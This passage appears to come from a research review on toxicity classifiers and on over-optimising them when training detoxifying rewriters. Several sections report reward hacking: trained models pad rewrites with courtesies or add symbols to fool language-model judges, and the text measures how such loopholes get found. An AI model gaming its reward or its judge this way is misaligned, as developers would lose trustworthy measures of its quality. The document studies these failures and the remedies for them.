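Adding similarity to the original to the reward helps with only some of these failures. "Please be kind" would score low on similarity to almost any insult, but adding a courtesy to an otherwise unchanged sentence would lower the score much less. The similarity reward may even favour rephrased hostility, because a rewrite that keeps the contempt is closer in meaning to the original than one that removes it. A model can also optimise similarity too closely, which may be why Yu and colleagues' rewriter stayed closer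 to the original wording than people did.

In English, the final system had a style accuracy of 0.922, up from 0.899 for an earlier version without the check, but similarity fell from 0.676 to 0.604. Lai-Lopez and colleagues had also trained the model further and changed other parts of the system, so the check may not be responsible for either difference. It could well have contributed to the loss of meaning, though, because the second pass starts from the first rewrite and can't restore content that the first rewrite dropped.

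The check didn't guarantee a low toxicity score either. In Chinese, style accuracy was only 0.281. This may be partly due to the official classifier, since even human rewrites in Chinese got very low automatic scores at PAN 2024.

### When one classifier labels, trains and grades

Over-optimisation is harder to notice if the final test shares the errors of the score used in training. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who labelled data with Perspective scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them.

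RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective both to select its prompts and to grade the models' continuations. Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective scores to select the non-toxic web documents on which they further trained GPT-2, one of the detoxification methods they tested.

Training on data selected with Perspective reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. For harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 48% to 23%. But steering GPT-2 with a different classifier lowered it to 17%, so using Perspective for both data selection and evaluation didn't guarantee the best score. Gehman and colleagues acknowledged that Perspective's biases limit what anyone can conclude about a detoxification method.

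Hartmann and colleagues also cite DExperts as a method trained on Perspective's labels, but this isn't quite right. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, using Jigsaw data that people had labelled. At each step, the method favours words that the non-toxic model finds likely and the toxic model finds unlikely:

P_new(word) ∝ P_base(word) × [P_non-toxic(word) / P_toxic(word)]^α

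A higher α gives stronger steering. Perspective graded all the methods in the comparison and selected the training data for one of DExperts' rivals. DExperts is linked to Perspective through Jigsaw's approach to labelling, not through its scores. The two could still share errors, for instance if the raters for both misread a dialect.

Grading with a second classifier makes the test fairer only to the extent that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. In the selection example, suppose classifier A picks the best of 100 rewrites, classifier B grades the winner, and both have an error variance of 1. The winner's true value is about 1.8. B's average score for it is also 1.8 if the two classifiers' errors are independent, about 2.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 3.5 if A and B are the same classifier.

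By this standard, the check in Lai-Lopez and colleagues' system was probably quite close to PAN's official grader. The check used DistilBERT and the official grader used XLM-R, but Lai-Lopez and colleagues trained theirs on the TextDetox toxicity dataset, which has about 5,000 sentences per language for most of the original languages, split roughly evenly between toxic and non-toxic. PAN's 2024 grader was trained on a set of the same size and balance. The two classifiers very likely shared many training labels, so both could misclassify a type of sentence that was mislabelled in the data.

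### Moderate optimisation has improved human ratings

Optimising a classifier score can still help. Welbl and colleagues found that their detoxification methods also reduced toxicity as rated by people, and that settings with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. In a smaller test, they prompted the model with tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English. With the strictest training filter, the average human toxicity rating of the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for the African-American English tweets and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the white-aligned ones. After filtering, Perspective still scored continuations of the African-American English tweets as more toxic than those of the white-aligned tweets, although human raters did not.

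Liu and colleagues also had people compare 960 pairs of continuations. Raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than they judged each rival method less toxic, including the one whose training data Perspective had selected. They chose DExperts as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than plain GPT-2, and rated the two equally fluent. Perspective's scores were therefore correct about the direction of the difference, despite the shared labelling approach.

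Polite-RL and SmurfCat, which both learned from classifier scores, also did well with human raters.

Several of these gains required little optimisation. Choosing one of up to four continuations cut Welbl and colleagues' toxicity measure for harmless prompts from 44% to 5%. Under the best-of-*n* formula, picking the best of four gives a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.6. Early in optimisation, the model still produces plenty of obvious abuse, which classifiers are good at recognising.

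The benefit of further optimisation becomes doubtful when the score is already close to its limit. Welbl and colleagues had reduced their toxicity measure to 1% for harmless prompts, and could not tell whether lower scores would mean less toxicity for readers or only more side effects. To find where the benefit becomes doubtful for a rewriting model, researchers would need people to rate its output for both toxicity and meaning at several stages of training.

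## Would a different grader or a constraint on training solve the problem?

To prevent over-optimisation, researchers have proposed changing the grader, limiting how far training can go, and having people check the output. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from tasks other than detoxification.

### A second classifier, or several

The simplest remedy, grading with a different classifier from the one used in training, helps little if both classifiers learned from the same labels.

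Suppose a rewriter produces 100 rewrites that are still toxic. Fifteen express contempt without rude words, and annotators labelled such remarks harmless in the training data. Classifiers A and B learned from those labels, so both pass all 15. Each also passes five of the other 85 by chance.

| Toxic rewrites | Number | A passes | A and B both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt without rude words | 15 | 15 | 15 |
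| Open insults | 85 | 5 | 0.3 on average |
| Total | 100 | 20 | About 15 |

Tested alone, each classifier catches 80 of 100 toxic rewrites. If their errors were independent, B would catch 16 of the 20 that A missed, but it catches only about five. Training on A's score makes B even less useful, because the rewriter learns to produce more of the veiled contempt that neither classifier detects.

A researcher who trained a rewriter on Perspective's scores and tested it with Detoxify could have this problem. Perspective's later model had far more training data than Detoxify, so *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) probably overstates the overlap when it describes the two as trained on the same dataset. But both rely on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so a test classifier trained on labels from different raters using a different definition would be a better check than one that differs only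 in architecture.

An ensemble combines several graders, usually by averaging their scores. If each of *k* graders has an error variance of σ² and any two graders' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With five graders and a ρ of 0.5, the error variance falls only to 0.6σ², and adding more graders cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 rewrites, with quality and error variances of 1, this ensemble would raise the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.0. Five graders with independent errors would raise it to 2.3, and a perfect grader would raise it to 2.5.

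Research on reward models also suggests that ensembles are only a partial solution. They "Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking", according to the title of a 2024 study cited by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) add in *One Bias After Another* that an ensemble can't single out and remove a particular bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three reward models designed to be robust, and all three favoured biased answers.

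### Rewards and thresholds for meaning and fluency

Rewards for meaning and fluency discourage generic rewrites such as "Please be kind", but they introduce their own errors. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward component gives the model something else to exploit.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens because reward models rely on several correlated features. Correction can even reverse a bias. When Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct answers to maths problems, an older reward model scored the long ones higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalised long answers so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher.

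AMEND uses thresholds as well as a weighted sum. Suppose one candidate changes the subject and scores 0 for toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 1.00 for fluency. Another keeps the point but is still a little rude, and scores 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. The weighted sum is 0.79 for the first candidate and 0.77 for the second, so the sum alone would favor the first. AMEND discards that candidate because its meaning score is below 0.72. AMEND can also reject every candidate if none passes the thresholds, which is sensible for messages with little content besides the insult.

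A threshold doesn't correct errors in the score it applies to, so a rewrite that reverses the writer's claim can still pass if the language model scoring it for meaning fails to detect the reversal. Wang also didn't compare AMEND with an otherwise identical system without thresholds, so the published results don't show how much the thresholds contribute.

A later version, AMEND Lite, makes one more edit if the chosen rewrite still contains toxic words. It keeps the edit only if the result passes the same thresholds and has a lower toxicity score or fewer toxic passages. On 100 new ParaDetox sentences, this raised the joint score from 0.611 to 0.660. In an earlier test, longer rounds of revision added almost nothing, and in one case the toxicity score rose from 0.08 to 0.78 between rounds.

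The joint score in that test is crude. Wang counted a rewrite as non-toxic if it contained no word from a list, and measured meaning by word overlap with the human reference. Masking the listed words therefore got a perfect style score, higher than AMEND Lite's 0.877, but a joint score of only 0.276 because the fluency measure penalised the gaps. Wang acknowledges that trained classifiers and blind human ratings are still needed.

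### A stronger KL penalty, or stopping early

If training fully optimised a reward *r* with a KL penalty of strength β, the probability of each rewrite *y* would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a faithful rewrite a probability of 0.50 and a version padded with courtesies 0.01. The classifier scores them 0.80 and 0.95. With a β of 0.02, the padded version ends up 36 times as likely as the faithful one. With a β of 0.1, the faithful one stays 11 times as likely.

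The stronger penalty would hold back a real improvement just as much, because the calculation would be the same if the unlikely rewrite with the score of 0.95 were actually better than the faithful one. A KL penalty therefore limits the damage from every kind of scoring error without correcting any of them, and it also limits what the rewriter can learn.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested the penalty on school maths problems, with a small language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, and that score was the reward. With no constraint, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early, because the model learned to add unnecessary symbols that fooled the judge. A KL penalty prevented most of this. Gradient regularisation, which steers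 training away from solutions where small changes to the model's weights change the reward sharply, also prevented it and gave higher final accuracy.

Stopping early works if developers can tell when quality has peaked. In maths they can check the answers, but a detoxification team has no such check, so it needs either human ratings or a grader that doesn't share the reward's errors. The size of the training gradient rose when the maths model began to fool the judge, so a similar rise could serve as a warning. The researchers caution that this signal could mislead with some reward functions.

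### Language models as the reward

Developers can give a language model written instructions for judging rewrites, such as to ignore courtesies or to check that a rewrite keeps the original's criticism. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's toxicity ratings matched people's much more closely than an ordinary classifier's did. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary text may not stay accurate when another model is trained to score well on it.

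Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with a language model's verdict as the only reward. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. When they compared two judges on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce some of the worthless answers that the judges accept. Without that preparation, the model exploited no judge within 300 training steps. What predicted the first flaw the model exploited was its "exposure":

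exposure = how often the model produces the flaw × how often the judge rewards it

Exposure is how often a flawed output appears multiplied by how often it earns an undeserved reward. A strange answer that always earns one but appears once in 100,000 attempts has an exposure of 0.001%, while a needless courtesy that appears in 5% of rewrites and earns one 40% of the time has an exposure of 2%. Detoxification may therefore be riskier than maths in this respect, since rewriters produce courtesies and vague wording without being taught to. Developers could measure both rates before training begins.

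Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. The closest equivalent in detoxification may be an insult with almost no other content, where every honest rewrite scores badly on at least one measure.

Rubrics make a judge's criteria explicit. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) combines scores for named behaviours into a reward, using weights that a model learns from people's preferences. If "adds thanks or apologies" is one of the behaviours, a developer can see and change its weight. The developer can also stop training from giving a positive weight to behaviour listed as undesirable. A rubric offers less protection against behaviours nobody thought to list, and *Rubric Dropout* found that rubric rewards can still rise while quality falls.

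*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) optimises a language model's instructions instead of its weights. A stronger model reads the first model's results and their rewards, then proposes better instructions. In three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, the resulting prompts often described the unwanted strategy in plain words. Another language model then deleted those passages, which reduced the unwanted behaviour and improved performance on the intended task.

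For a rewriter, the equivalent would be to find and delete an instruction such as "thank the reader in every reply". Biddulph and Carroll made the problem easier by telling the editing model which behaviour to remove, and they didn't test detoxification. They checked their AI judges against two people, who agreed with the judges on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%.

### Do reward models favour polite wording?

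Replacing a politeness classifier with a reward model or language-model judge won't stop a rewriter from adding courtesies if these graders also generally favour polite wording. The evidence for such a bias is mixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reported that one reward model learned to give high scores to apologies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges prefer several superficial features more strongly than people do. For the judges, the gap was largest for length and vagueness. A preference for vagueness matters in detoxification because a vague rewrite can drop the specific complaint along with the insult.

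Other findings suggest the opposite. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to factual questions. All five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Hedging is a common way to soften criticism, so these models might give lower scores to some polite rewrites. Verhoeven and colleagues included four measures of politeness among the 84 features they examined in reward models, but the shortcuts they emphasise are length and compliance with the user's request.

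Fein and colleagues also tested a way to remove a known bias from a reward model. They average the model's internal representations of answers with and without a feature, such as the hedge, and take the difference as a direction, **p**. They then subtract the part of each representation **h** that lies along it:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

This reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position without significantly reducing general accuracy. Biases towards agreeing with the user and towards particular models' writing styles were harder to remove. Researchers could test the method on courtesy with pairs of rewrites that differ only in an added "thank you".

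Language models can also miss indirect rudeness when they judge politeness. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a language model judge classified rewrites by politeness strategy and matched the researchers' labels for 91% of the 43 rewrites on which both researchers had agreed. On an outside dataset of feedback about performances, it matched only 70% of the labels and recognised one of 14 indirect criticisms. The people who labelled that dataset could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism because they knew what the speaker really thought, which a judge that sees only the sentence doesn't know.

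### What is left after Perspective closes

Once Perspective closes, researchers will have to choose among tools that differ in who defines toxicity and whether old results can be repeated. The table comes mainly from a comparison by Hartmann and colleagues. The language count for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text for harmful content, comes from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance games.

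| Tool | Can researchers keep one version? | Languages | Who defines toxicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by saving the open model | 7 | Jigsaw, through its labelled comments |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No, the model behind its "latest" label can change | Nearly 40 | OpenAI, through 13 fixed categories |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, if they save both the model and the prompt | Depends on the model | Whoever writes the policy prompt |

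Detoxify is the easiest to keep unchanged, but it covers fewer languages than Perspective's 18. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's endpoint covers the most languages, but it may not work equally well in all of them. Its scores could also change without notice, as Perspective's do.

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, which judge text against a written policy that the user supplies. This suits detoxification because the user can write a policy that matches the task. For example, "this damn code is garbage" would be allowed under a policy that forbids insults to people but not under one that forbids all profanity. But a small change to the policy can change a system's style accuracy even if its rewrites stay the same. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers have recorded prompt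 versions no more carefully than model versions.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that definition stops applying. They want a successor that reports its accuracy for each language and gives scores that reflect how much people agree about a text. They also argue that the organisation this requires is feasible. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, already gives each test a version number, and Meta handed its Dynabench testing platform to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

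### How researchers evaluate detoxification now

Recent studies mix old classifiers, language-model judges and small human samples. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still used Perspective, citing its credibility in academic research while acknowledging its biases. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* tested two language models for rating posts from 1 to 5 and used the one that agreed less with people, because the other cost nearly ten times as much.

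*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a language model's own output less toxic by adjusting the parts of the network that it identifies as causing toxicity. It measures toxicity with Detoxify and fluency with GPT-4o-mini ratings from 0 to 2. At the strongest setting for Llama 3 8B on ParaDetox, the toxicity score fell from 0.48 to 0.01, but fluency fell from 1.47 to 0.45. This nearly unreadable output would have looked like the best result if toxicity had been the only measure.

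Two people also rated 60 outputs from a more moderate setting without knowing which method had produced them. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 for the original model to 0.184, consistent with Detoxify's scores. But with 60 outputs per method, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.07, so the sample is too small to confirm the improvement. The raters' average fluency score fell from 1.89 to 1.79, while GPT-4o-mini's average across the same three datasets stayed at 1.46.

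In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite toxic training data so that models trained on it become less toxic. They use Detoxify and a similarity score to choose among candidate rewrites, then use Detoxify again to grade the trained models. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

The apparent circularity of using the same classifier twice doesn't explain this gain. In a test of the system's components, choosing among three candidates raised the toxicity probability from 0.26 to 0.28 and brought the rewrites closer to the originals. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from steering the rewriter away from words favoured by a model trained on toxic text. Quality is a larger concern, because the variety of three-word sequences in the trained model's output fell by about half. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the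 output may become formulaic and that they lack a systematic human evaluation.

Language models are now also used in place of human raters. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) used GPT-4.1 this way when testing whether language models could write the toxic half of the training pairs. It compared BART rewriters trained on human-written or machine-written insults, using ParaDetox. The joint score, J, was 0.481 with human data and between 0.322 and 0.459 with synthetic data. GPT-4.1 also preferred the rewriter trained on human data, in 51% to 62% of comparisons that weren't ties.

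Both graders therefore rate human data as better, but they may differ on how much better. A preference of 51% is close to a tie on a test set of 671 sentences. GPT-4.1's strongest preference, 62%, was against a system with a J of 0.362, although four other systems had lower scores. Those four may not have been in the comparison, since the researchers say it covered their best synthetic models. They call it a "human evaluation", but GPT-4.1 was the judge, so the agreement is between two automatic graders.

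*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) also illustrates how a generator and a judge can rely on the same cues. It uses the Stanford Politeness Corpus to find words that are unusually common in polite, neutral or impolite requests. As a model writes, the method makes those words more likely if the model already gives them a reasonable probability. GPT-4o then judged the output using a prompt that listed surface cues such as thanks and apologies.

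With GPT-4o as the judge, the larger of two Llama models produced the intended level of politeness 77% of the time with steering and 57% with prompting alone. For some levels, steered text matched its label at least as often as the human-written originals did. An and colleagues suggest that steering can express a style more cleanly than the original data. Another possible explanation is that steering simply produces more of the cues GPT-4o was told to look for. Asking people to rate the same texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

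### Human checks and the case for better graders

Developers could also pause a rewriter's training at intervals, have people rate a fixed set of rewrites, and stop training when the ratings fell while the classifier score kept rising. At the prices PAN paid for English ratings in 2024, checking 400 rewrites at each of ten stages would cost about $260. If people approved about 80% of the rewrites, each estimate would have a margin of error of four percentage points.

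The result of using human raters would depend on what they are asked. Ziegenbein and colleagues' raters preferred the rewriter that kept the least meaning, so a check based on overall preference could approve the wrong version. Raters unfamiliar with a dialect may also make the same mistakes as the classifier.

Researchers who want to keep improving automatic graders can point to their progress and usefulness. PAN's 2025 measures matched human ratings better than its 2024 measures did, and CausalDetox's fluency score exposed a failure that toxicity scores alone would have hidden. Automatic graders also let a team test hundreds of versions. Those who think claims of success need human ratings can reply that automatic graders have been least reliable at telling strong systems apart, and that an improved grader can lose accuracy once someone trains against it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend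 human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. They would also require anyone using a language-model judge to publish its settings and prompt.

The two sides disagree about whether a good grader stays good when a model is optimised against it, which an experiment could test. Researchers would train four copies of one model, each with a different reward: a toxicity classifier, an ensemble, a classifier combined with meaning and fluency scores, or a language-model judge. Saving each copy at four stages of training would give 16 versions. Before collecting human ratings, they would choose a separate automatic grader and publish its ranking of the versions. People would then rate each version's rewrites of the same 300 sentences, which would cost about $310 at PAN's 2024 prices. This would be enough to detect differences of about eight percentage points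 between versions.

If the automatic ranking matched the human one both early and late in training, and did so again with new rewriters, an occasional human audit might be enough. If the rankings matched well early but poorly later, automatic scores would still be useful for development, but a claim that the final model had improved would need human ratings.
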